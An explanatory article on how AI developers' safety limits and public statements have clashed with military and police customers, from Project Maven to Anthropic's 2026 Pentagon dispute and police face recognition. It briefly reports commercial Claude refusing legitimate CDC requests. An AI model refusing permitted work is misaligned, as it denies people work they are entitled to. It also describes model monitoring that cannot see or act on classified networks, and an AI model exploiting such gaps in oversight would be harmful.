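# AI developers' public safety statements and their disputes with government customers

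## How governments buy AI and how companies limit its use

Companies that develop artificial intelligence sell it to armies, intelligence agencies and police forces. Several of them have also told the public that their systems are not fit for some of the work those customers do. This has led to disputes since 2018 involving Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and the police equipment maker Axon. The largest dispute, in 2026, was between Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, and it led to a government blacklisting and two conflicting court rulings. (The department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025; "the Pentagon" covers both names.) In most of these cases the company had both made public statements and refused to allow certain uses, so it is not obvious whether the customer objected to the statements, the refusal or something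 else. Answering that requires some knowledge of how governments buy AI.

### From the developer to the user

Government agencies can get AI models in several ways. An agency can sign a contract with the developer. The developer can also license the model to a prime contractor, the company that holds an agency's main contract and puts the parts together. The usual example is Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to military and police users. Or a cloud provider can offer the model among the computing services that an agency already rents. Police forces buy AI in the same ways, and often get it as a feature of another product, such as a body camera.

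Claude reached the Pentagon through all of these routes at once. US defense and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's suit against the government. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's versions of the model for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a direct two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Defense contractors were also building Claude into their own products, or using it to write them, so an agency could depend on Claude without buying it directly.

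How a government buys an AI model determines who has agreed to the developer's conditions. Where the Pentagon used Claude through a partner's platform, the partner was the one that had agreed to Anthropic's conditions. In such arrangements, the developer has no direct agreement with the users and depends on the partner to pass its conditions on.

### Where a limit can sit

A developer can put a limit in the model's training, in software that monitors the model in use, or in the contract. The earliest of these is training, in which the developer teaches the model to refuse certain requests. This training applies on any network where the model runs, and nobody has to enforce it. But it is imprecise, because the model usually receives a prompt without information about the operation behind it, and large language models, the text-producing systems that include Claude, sometimes behave in ways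 their makers did not intend. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency with good reason to ask, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to get the agency a usable model. That error was noticed because it interfered with a user's work. If a model on a classified network wrongly complies with a request, nobody there has the same reason to complain, and the developer will probably never hear of it.

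Filters and monitoring work while the model is in use. In the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect activity the company considers harmful as it happens, and sometimes intervene. A company that runs such software on its own servers can see a breach and stop it. It can do neither on classified networks, which are closed off from the public internet. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Engineers often call training, filters and monitoring a model's "safety stack", to distinguish them from contract terms.

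A company's usage policy is the set of contract terms that list what customers may not do. Anthropic's policy rules out "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". The version that the Pentagon's platform partners accepted was looser than the commercial one and permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Red lines are uses that a company will not permit for any customer, including governments.

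A usage policy is only a promise, which the company can enforce by suing, ending the contract or declining to renew it. To do any of these, it must first learn of the breach. Anthropic could not view the Pentagon's prompts, so it would have had to hear of a violation from a partner, a journalist or the Pentagon itself. It also could not have stopped a violation directly, because once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not access it, alter it or shut it down. Even an update required training a new model and delivering it as a replacement.

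This account rests largely on evidence from Anthropic, which had a strong motive to submit it because the government was accusing the company of keeping a back door into its models. But the government uses those systems and was well placed to contradict the company. It offered no rebuttal, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the government had backed away from the accusation by August 2026. The facts are also specific to one company's arrangements. A developer that persuades an agency to use the model on the developer's own servers can see and control more of what happens.

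### Not ready, not right, or too dangerous

Companies give quite different reasons for holding a system back, and some of those reasons expire.

A *reliability objection* is that the system is not yet dependable enough for a particular use. Anthropic raised one when it told the Pentagon that lethal autonomous warfare was beyond Claude's current ability. An *objection of principle* is that the use is wrong however well the system works. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this kind of objection in a January 2026 essay that called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies". A *danger warning* is that a model is capable enough to cause serious harm if it becomes widely available. Anthropic gave such a warning in April 2026 about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model.

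Good test results can answer the objection that a model isn't reliable enough. They don't answer an objection on principle, and may even strengthen it, since a surveillance system that works is more worrying than one that doesn't. A warning that a model is dangerous is not an argument against government use, because officials may well want a model sooner if they hear it can break into well-defended networks.

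Companies do not always separate limits based on a model's reliability from limits based on law or values. Anthropic gave the Pentagon two reasons for refusing mass domestic surveillance, the monitoring of a country's own residents in bulk. It said that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A better model would fix the over-collection but not the gap in the law. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that its proposed limits came from knowledge of how its models behave, while maintaining that giving them up would "contradict our deeply held values". A customer could reasonably wonder whether the limits would ever lapse.

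These statements don't restrict anyone by themselves. A company can publish all three and still sell its AI without conditions. It can also put conditions in a contract without disclosing them publicly.

### What "any lawful use" changes

Under a usage policy, a government can use a company's AI only in ways that both the law and the policy allow. An "any lawful use" clause, sometimes worded "all lawful uses" or "all lawful purposes", removes the policy's limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the clause Pentagon policy for its AI vendors in January 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A company that accepts the clause can still say it thinks a use is unwise, but the contract gives it no ground to object unless the use is illegal. In practice, the agency's own lawyers are the first to decide whether a use is legal,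 and if the work is classified, the company may not know the question came up.

The clause matters only where the law permits something that the company would forbid. It also does not change the model, so a model trained to refuse a request can still refuse it under a contract that allows everything.

President Trump went further in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National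 Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), interprets this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not mention usage policies, but this reading is plausible because a company that may withdraw its model over a breach can, in a sense, prevent its use.

### What the Pentagon's rules require of autonomous weapons

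How much a company concedes on weapons by accepting "any lawful use" depends on what US rules allow. The Pentagon does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each strike, though many people think it does. The governing policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the policy to reporters, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

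The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone switches it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Weapons that an operator supervises and can stop also count as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both types must be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

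That phrase matters most, and it does not require a human decision on every shot. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where to release a weapon, how long it may operate and what class of target it may attack, then let it find the targets. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the revision for keeping the old wording and missing a chance to clear up its ambiguity.

What the directive adds is a review by senior officials. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. A similar group must approve it again before troops receive it. The reviewers check, among other things, that:

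- the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or ask for instructions;
- the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- testing covers realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures;
- lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

For example, a missile that guides itself to a truck an officer has picked out is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, while a sailor watches and can stop it, is autonomous, but the directive exempts supervised defenses of this kind. A drone that patrols an area and attacks any tank of a certain model is autonomous and not exempt, because a model of tank is a general class, not a target that an operator has selected. The drone needs both approvals, but once it has them, the directive doesn't require a human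 to approve each tank. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need."

The directive is also fairly narrow. It binds only the Pentagon, and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the CIA, police forces and border agencies fall outside it. It does not cover cyber weapons, or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The last exclusion matters for language models, which are more likely to sift intelligence and propose targets than to steer a missile. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that such targeting software should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

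Even some Pentagon leaders have mistaken the policy's review for a bureaucratic barrier to building autonomous systems at all, according to a writer in Lawfare, a journal of national security law. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, found that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. This can mislead anyone drafting a contract, because AI companies that refuse to supply "fully autonomous weapons" usually mean weapons with no human in the decision, a category that the directive does not contain.

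The directive is also departmental policy, not a statute, so a company that relies on it to limit "any lawful use" is relying on rules that its customer, the Pentagon, can rewrite. In June 2026 Trump gave the department 90 days to issue an update and told it to review the policy every year after that.

### When the two sides cannot agree

When a supplier will not sell on the terms a government wants, the government ordinarily buys elsewhere. Federal contracting rules make this simple, since an agency can end a contract "for convenience", without alleging fault. Both sides in the Anthropic dispute acknowledged this option. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move Claude off the Pentagon's systems if the Pentagon decided Anthropic was the wrong vendor, and Hegseth told the company there were many others to choose from. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which ruled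 against the government on most points, called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

When an agency and an AI company end a contract, the company loses a customer and the agency has to find, test and approve a replacement. This can take a long time for classified work. The Pentagon, for example, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting its Top Secret facility clearance. The company can still sell to everyone else, including other agencies and the Pentagon's own contractors. Excluding a supplier as a supply chain risk is a separate power, which Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage and subversion.

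## Google and the Pentagon, from Project Maven to classified work

Google's first dispute with the Pentagon began with objections from its own employees. In 2018 the company declined to renew its Project Maven contract, and the Pentagon took the work to other suppliers. Employees objected again in 2026, to a much broader agreement, but Google signed it.

### What Project Maven did with drone video

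The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Global News quoted the department's aim of turning this data into "actionable intelligence and insights". The project used image recognition, in which engineers train a model on pictures where people have labeled vehicles, buildings and other objects. The model then marks things that look similar in new footage and follows them from frame to frame, and an analyst checks the marks.

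Google supplied software for Project Maven. It said the software would handle only unclassified data and would flag images for people to review, according to 9to5Google. Google also said the project would "save lives" and spare people "highly tedious work" (Greig, 2018, *Google employees demand end to company's AI work with Defense Department*).

Both statements may have been true, but a record of which vehicle went where also helps an officer choose a target. The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* noted that the technology could improve the targeting of drone strikes. Maven's software did not select or attack targets by itself, so it fell outside the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons.

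### The staff letter and the AI Principles

By early April 2018, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the number later reached about 4,000. They asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". IT-Online's *Google workers protest Pentagon deal* (2018) printed the letter, which opens with the belief that "Google should not be in the business of war".

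The signers objected on principle, not because the software misidentified vehicles. They thought it might well make drone strikes more accurate, and they did not want Google to help with that. They also warned that the project would damage Google's brand and its ability to hire, which gave managers who did not share their moral view a business reason to listen.

Fortune (2018), citing Gizmodo, reported that about a dozen employees resigned over Maven in May. At the start of June, Google said it would not renew the contract. The letter had asked Google to cancel the work, but the company let the existing term run out.

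CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported what came days later: Pichai published a set of AI Principles, which Google called "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". The document named four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
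- weapons, and other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- technology that gathers or uses information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms";
- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google added that it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue.

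This was much less than the staff had asked for. The principles may not even have ruled out Maven, whose main purpose was to analyze video. The surveillance clause depended on "internationally accepted norms" that Google did not list. Kelleher (2018) called the pledge vague in the title of an article, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google also said it would consider whether it was providing general-purpose tools or building custom ones, a distinction it used again in 2026.

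### JEDI and the Pentagon's defenders

In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract went beyond the government security certifications it held. In its statement, Google did not say which reason mattered more. It added that it would have bid for a portion if the Pentagon had been willing to split the contract among several suppliers. Because Google lacked some of the certifications, it gave up less by withdrawing, which makes the decision weaker evidence that the principles had force than is often claimed.

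Robert Work, who had set up Maven as deputy defense secretary, accepted that the project might contribute to a strike but said it could also save the lives of troops and civilians. He also found it odd that Google would refuse this project while running an AI research center in China. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee in March 2019 that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Jeff Bezos, whose company Amazon was bidding for JEDI, said the country would be in trouble if large technology companies refused to work with the Pentagon.

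None of this fully answers the staff's objection, because someone can think a company should stay out of war without thinking the war effort is useless. But the defenders were right that the refusal would not stop the work. Palantir and other contractors took over Maven, and Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* notes that the contractors later included Anthropic.

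### How Google came back

Google began returning to Pentagon work well before it changed its AI Principles. In December 2022 it won a share of the $9 billion cloud program that replaced JEDI, which the Pentagon had canceled the year before. On February 4, 2025, it removed the principles' exclusions of weapons and surveillance. Google cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. It also argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together, including on national security.

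Google replaced the exclusions with a general commitment to proceed where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, with human oversight and respect for international law. The 2018 principles had used a similar test, but only for technology that might cause harm in general. They had excluded weapons and abusive surveillance outright so that nobody would have to weigh them case by case.

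Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement and later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind until June 2026, argues in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that the deletion contradicts this claim. DeepMind had also made its own promises. Hassabis has said that the terms of its sale to Google in 2014 ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology, and in 2018 the laboratory signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

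Soon afterward, in July 2025, Google won a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon's AI office, as Kelly (2025) announced in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI got similar contracts. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) used more than 400 pages of contract documents to show that Google was selling advice as well as software. Google agreed to inform the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief officials on adversaries' "AI tactics and techniques", and lead seminars on the responsible use of AI.

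Google has become one of the Pentagon's main AI suppliers. In December 2025 the Pentagon chose Google's Gemini models to launch GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work open to its roughly three million civilian and military employees, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025). Constantin (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* that the platform had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million by mid-June 2026. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did not join until the end of August, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

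### The drone contest that Google left

Google still turned down some work. Early in 2026 it entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software that would turn a commander's spoken orders, such as "left", into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. Google's entry advanced, but on February 11 the company told the government that it was withdrawing, citing a lack of "resourcing". Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review.

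Later stages of the contest were to cover "launch to termination", according to the full Bloomberg report, which UAS Vision reprinted. A Google spokesperson did not answer questions about the review and said the company wanted to focus on work where its models were most effective. If the ethics review did decide the matter, Google objected on principle but gave its customer a practical excuse. This avoided a quarrel, but it also meant that the Pentagon learned nothing about Google's limits, and neither did the public until Bloomberg's report in April.

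### The classified agreement

Google and the Pentagon signed an agreement for classified work at 4 p.m. on Monday, April 27, 2026, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Formally it amended the existing contract. The technology news site The Information reported the terms, citing one unnamed source. Reuters could not verify them, as The Standard's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon The Information reports* records. They are said to include the following:

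- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- The parties agree that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons, a term that takes in the selection of targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google gets no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

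The second term probably isn't a red line, though it resembles one. Charlie Bullock, a senior researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, argued in a post on X quoted by Transformer that "should not" imposes no enforceable obligation, whereas "shall not" would. The qualifier about human oversight weakens the term further because it leaves "appropriate" undefined, much as the Pentagon's own weapons directive does. The qualifier can also be read as applying to surveillance, which would make mass surveillance acceptable with suitable human oversight.

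The fourth term may matter more in practice, because an "any lawful use" clause does not by itself stop a model from refusing requests. Bullock interprets the fourth term to mean that Google must remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful purpose. If that is right, Google has given up its technical limits as well as its contractual ones. Bullock and other experts judged the terms weaker than those OpenAI had published from its own Pentagon agreement.

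All of this depends on the reported wording. On May 1 a Pentagon release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, named Google among eight companies cleared for "lawful operational use" on classified networks but gave no contract terms. In a July letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for the full text and complained that the department had refused to give Congress or the public any meaningful detail (Warren, 2026). In September, The Intercept was still waiting for Google's classified amendment.

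Google defended the agreement as responsible. A spokesperson said that the company was giving the Pentagon access to its standard models, not building custom ones, and that it still held to a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI both claim these as red lines. The Pentagon has no duty to observe them, so they are closer to statements of opinion.

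### A protest that failed

More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse classified work. Its organizers sent it on the day the agreement was signed. The signers argued that Google could not see how its models were used on classified networks, so the only sure way to avoid contributing to abuses was to stay off those networks. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

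Turner had tried a narrower approach with a 25-page proposal, described in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). It would have allowed uses such as missile defense, ruled out targeting without human control, and created an internal body to review contracts. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected such terms, but thinks Google could then have refused a deal.

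As far as outsiders can tell, the protest did not change the agreement. Google did not announce the deal to its staff, and told them in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Turner left on June 9. A director who worked on Android security also resigned, saying management had lost its "moral compass", as Collins (2026) reported in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a signer of the 2018 weapons pledge, left by August, though no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon. In October, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cited a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to leave.

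The 2018 employee letter worked and the 2026 one failed partly because employees had lost bargaining power. A former engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers across the industry, and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists employees used to organize. In 2024 Google fired more than two dozen people who had protested against a cloud contract with Israel. The company also had more at stake by 2026. Maven was a small pilot that Google could drop without consequence. By April 2026 the Pentagon was demanding "any lawful use" from all its AI suppliers, OpenAI and xAI had agreed, and the government had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing.

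Concerns about reliability were a small part of the 2026 protest. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan warned that nobody had trained or evaluated Google's general-purpose models for military uses, and said they were too large and slow to run on a drone. Turner worried that a classified data center would lack people trained to check a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. Engineers could in principle fix these problems, but that would not have answered most of the protesters' objections, which were about surveillance and killing.

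### What leaving cost, and what the pledge was worth

Google lost little money by leaving Maven. The Next Web put the contract at a few million dollars, though the project later became worth more than a billion to Palantir. Giving up JEDI looked like a much larger loss, but the Pentagon canceled that contract in 2021 and Google got a share of its replacement. No official tried to bar the company from government work, even though it had published a list of things it would not build.

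The longer-lasting damage was to Google's reputation as a supplier. In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in a passage that Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018. They feared that it "could bow out again", and their concern had grown because Google researchers, including Dean, had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The account comes from a few unnamed people, and the reluctance did not prevent a deal six weeks later. Still, these officials objected more to Google's departure, and the chance of another, than to its principles.

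The exclusions in the AI Principles lasted six years and eight months. They probably had some effect, since Google cited them when it gave up JEDI. But no customer or regulator could enforce them, and the company could delete them at any time. Only the employees who had forced Google to adopt them had been able to make deleting them harmful to the company, and by 2025 they no longer could. Turner concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation, because people do not reliably keep ethical pledges under pressure.

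That argument is persuasive about enforcement, but the wording of the pledge was also a problem. The 2018 text excluded technology whose principal purpose was to injure people, and a general-purpose model does not have that purpose, however a military uses it. Google could have kept its weapons exclusion word for word and still argued that the classified agreement complied. The surveillance exclusion would have been harder to get around, because it covered technology that gathers or uses information in ways that violate international norms. To keep that promise, Google would have needed to know how the Pentagon was using Gemini, which it had no way to find out on a classified network.

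## Face recognition for police: Microsoft, Amazon and Axon

Google's employees objected to military work regardless of how well the software performed. In the same years, companies that made face recognition for police had a narrower dispute over how often the software misidentified people. Microsoft said publicly that such errors would be too frequent in at least one police use, and Axon, the leading US supplier of police body cameras, said the same about its own products. Amazon defended its software's accuracy but later suspended police use of it.

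### How a face search produces false matches

Face recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, between the face of the person holding it and the owner's stored picture. A police search usually compares one face with every picture in a database, and each comparison adds another chance of error.

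Two photos of the same person are never identical, so someone has to set a *confidence threshold*, the score above which the software reports a match. With a higher threshold, the software reports fewer false matches but misses more people who are in the database. The score often appears as a percentage, which can mislead, because a match at 80% does not have an 80% chance of being correct. That chance also depends on the size of the database and on whether the person is in it.

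A test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) shows how small error rates add up. In July 2018 the group used Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, to compare photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. Snow (2018) reported in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the software wrongly matched 28 members to other people. The test cost $12.33, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*.

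The test involved about 13.4 million comparisons (535 × 25,000). If each of the 28 members had one false match, the software erred about once in 478,000 comparisons. That sounds excellent, yet it linked more than 5% of Congress to a stranger's arrest photo. For someone who is not in the database, the number of false matches to expect is the number of pictures multiplied by the error rate per comparison. At the rate in the ACLU's test, that gives:

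| Pictures in the database | False matches to expect per person searched |
|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0.015 (one for every 68 people) |
| 25,000 | 0.05 (one for every 19 people) |
| 1,000,000 | 2.1 |

This is a simplification, since some faces are easier to confuse than others. An agency with a million pictures would also probably set a higher threshold, or have an officer look through the few closest matches. But those are the people in the database who look most like the suspect, so the officer's task is hard.

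### Amazon's defense and the federal study

Amazon replied that the ACLU had left the threshold at its default of 80%, and that the company recommended 99% for police work. It also said that people should use the results to inform their own judgment and "not to make fully autonomous decisions", according to Axios' *Why it matters* (2018). An Amazon spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that Rekognition had helped prevent human trafficking and reunite missing children with their families.

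Amazon was right that the threshold matters, and the ACLU's result does not show how Rekognition would have performed at 99%. But the ACLU had used the default setting, and as Axios pointed out, nothing prevented police from doing the same. By only recommending the higher threshold, Amazon left the decision to each department. It could have required that threshold in its contracts or built it into the version that police used.

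People of color made up about 40% of the false matches but 20% of Congress. That is about 11 people, compared with the five or six an even spread would have given. The difference is suggestive, but the sample is small. The false matches included six members of the Congressional Black Caucus, according to the ACLU of Northern California.

Much better evidence came in December 2019 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Its report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), covered tests of 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from government databases. The study had 13 parts, 11 on one-to-one comparison and two on searching a database, according to Privacy SOS. It counted false positives, in which the software matches two different people, and false negatives,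 in which it fails to match two pictures of the same person.

NIST reported that most of the algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups. In one-to-one comparisons, false positives were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Tests of database searches, which are closer to police work, used 1.6 million FBI arrest photos and found higher rates of false positives for African American women. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) noted that such errors could lead to false accusations, but that not every algorithm had this problem, and the most equitable ones were among the most accurate.

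The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, emphasized absolute error rates, noting that only four of 116 algorithms tested on US arrest photos had a false match rate above 1% for any demographic group. This is fair evidence against the belief that the software is usually wrong about Black faces. It is much less reassuring for database searches, because a 1% error rate per comparison would produce 250 false matches in a search of 25,000 pictures. Most algorithms did far better than 1%, as they would need to for searches of this size.

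Amazon had not submitted Rekognition for testing, so the federal study did not settle the argument about it. The study did show that police forces needed to judge each face recognition product separately, because an objection about reliability might be correct for one product but out of date for another.

### Microsoft refuses a California agency

Microsoft refused to sell face recognition to a California law enforcement agency over uneven error rates before NIST published its numbers. Brad Smith, the company's president, said at a Stanford University conference in April 2019 that the agency had asked to put the technology in officers' cars and body cameras. Officers wanted to scan the face of everyone they pulled over and compare it with pictures of suspects, according to his remarks quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on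 human rights concerns*.

Microsoft concluded that police would hold innocent women and minorities for questioning more often than others, because developers had trained the software mostly on pictures of white men. Smith did not name the agency, so the only account of this refusal is Microsoft's. The reasoning is consistent with how database searches work, though, because if officers scan everyone they stop, most of those people will not be in the database, and any match for them will be false.

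Microsoft refused some government customers but was willing to supply a prison in the United States, according to GeekWire. VOA's *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software* reported that the company had concluded the technology would improve safety there. A prison has a limited number of faces to compare, and the inmates' identities are already known. Microsoft declined on principle to put the software on cameras across a foreign capital, where Smith said it would have suppressed freedom of assembly.

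### The pauses of June 2020

In late May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against police violence spread across the United States. IBM said in the second week of June that it would stop selling face recognition for the foreseeable future. Amazon then barred police from using its face recognition for a year. The next day Brad Smith said that Microsoft would not sell face recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*).

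Microsoft refused a sale in 2019 because the software would make mistakes. In 2020 it was waiting for Congress to act, so more accurate software would no longer have been enough. Amazon never conceded that Rekognition was too inaccurate for police. It said a one-year pause might give Congress time to write suitable rules, and when Congress had not done so by May 2021, Amazon extended the pause until further notice.

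Both pauses were therefore open-ended, and neither company has announced an end. Congress had passed no national law on police face recognition by the end of 2025, so Microsoft's condition remained unmet. In 2024 Microsoft also barred US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition. Microsoft's pledge covers only US police, not federal agencies or foreign customers such as the Israeli military. IBM's exit was less complete than it sounded, because in 2023 the company took a British government contract for a biometrics system that included face matching.

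### Axon follows its ethics board

Axon, formerly called Taser, had more influence over police use of face recognition than the large technology companies. In 2019 it served 47 of the 69 largest US police agencies, according to Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras*. If Axon had added face matching to its body cameras, many officers would have had it without their departments buying a separate system.

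In August 2018, Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, told investors on a call that face recognition was not accurate enough to guide officers' decisions, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. Axon had set up an ethics board that year, with outside experts in computing, policing, law and civil liberties. In June 2019 the board published a 42-page report advising against face matching on body cameras, calling the technology "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use".

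The board also made two demands that had little to do with accuracy. It would not endorse face recognition that a police force could customize completely, and it said that no jurisdiction should adopt the technology without an open, democratic process. Whether face matching on body cameras could ever be ethical was a question that the board left for later, according to the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*. (The Policing Project, a center at New York University, ran the board's meetings.)

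Axon accepted the advice the day the report came out. *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019) reports that the company promised only not to put face matching on its cameras "at this time" and said that research would continue. Axon agreed with the board that the technology wasn't ready, but didn't promise to wait for public consent.

### The drone and the end of the board

The relationship broke down over a different product, a drone carrying a Taser. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial, in which police would have used the drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. On June 2, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and connect them to surveillance cameras.

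Nine of the board's 13 members resigned four days later. They wrote in *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022) that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them and that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Axon paused the project and said it had meant the announcement to start a conversation (*Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone*, Government Fleet, 2022).

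The members who resigned still counted the face recognition decision as evidence that they had influenced Axon. They had known from the start that their role was only advisory. Axon's chief executive already thought face recognition was not ready when the company followed the board's advice, so the decision is weak evidence that the board could have stopped a feature Axon wanted.

### Face matching returns in Edmonton

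Axon returned to face matching in December 2025, in a trial with the police in Edmonton, Canada. Rick Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, called the trial "early-stage field research", not a product launch. Smith wrote that the company had paused in 2019 even though "agencies wanted it", and that the technology had since become "significantly more accurate".

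Up to 50 officers wore the cameras, which compared faces with police photos whenever an officer was actively recording. The officers received no alerts, and specially trained colleagues checked possible matches later, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition using Body Worn* (2025). The Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested on Canadian city's* reported that the watch lists held 6,341 people whom police had flagged as dangerous or likely to escape and 724 people with warrants for serious crimes.

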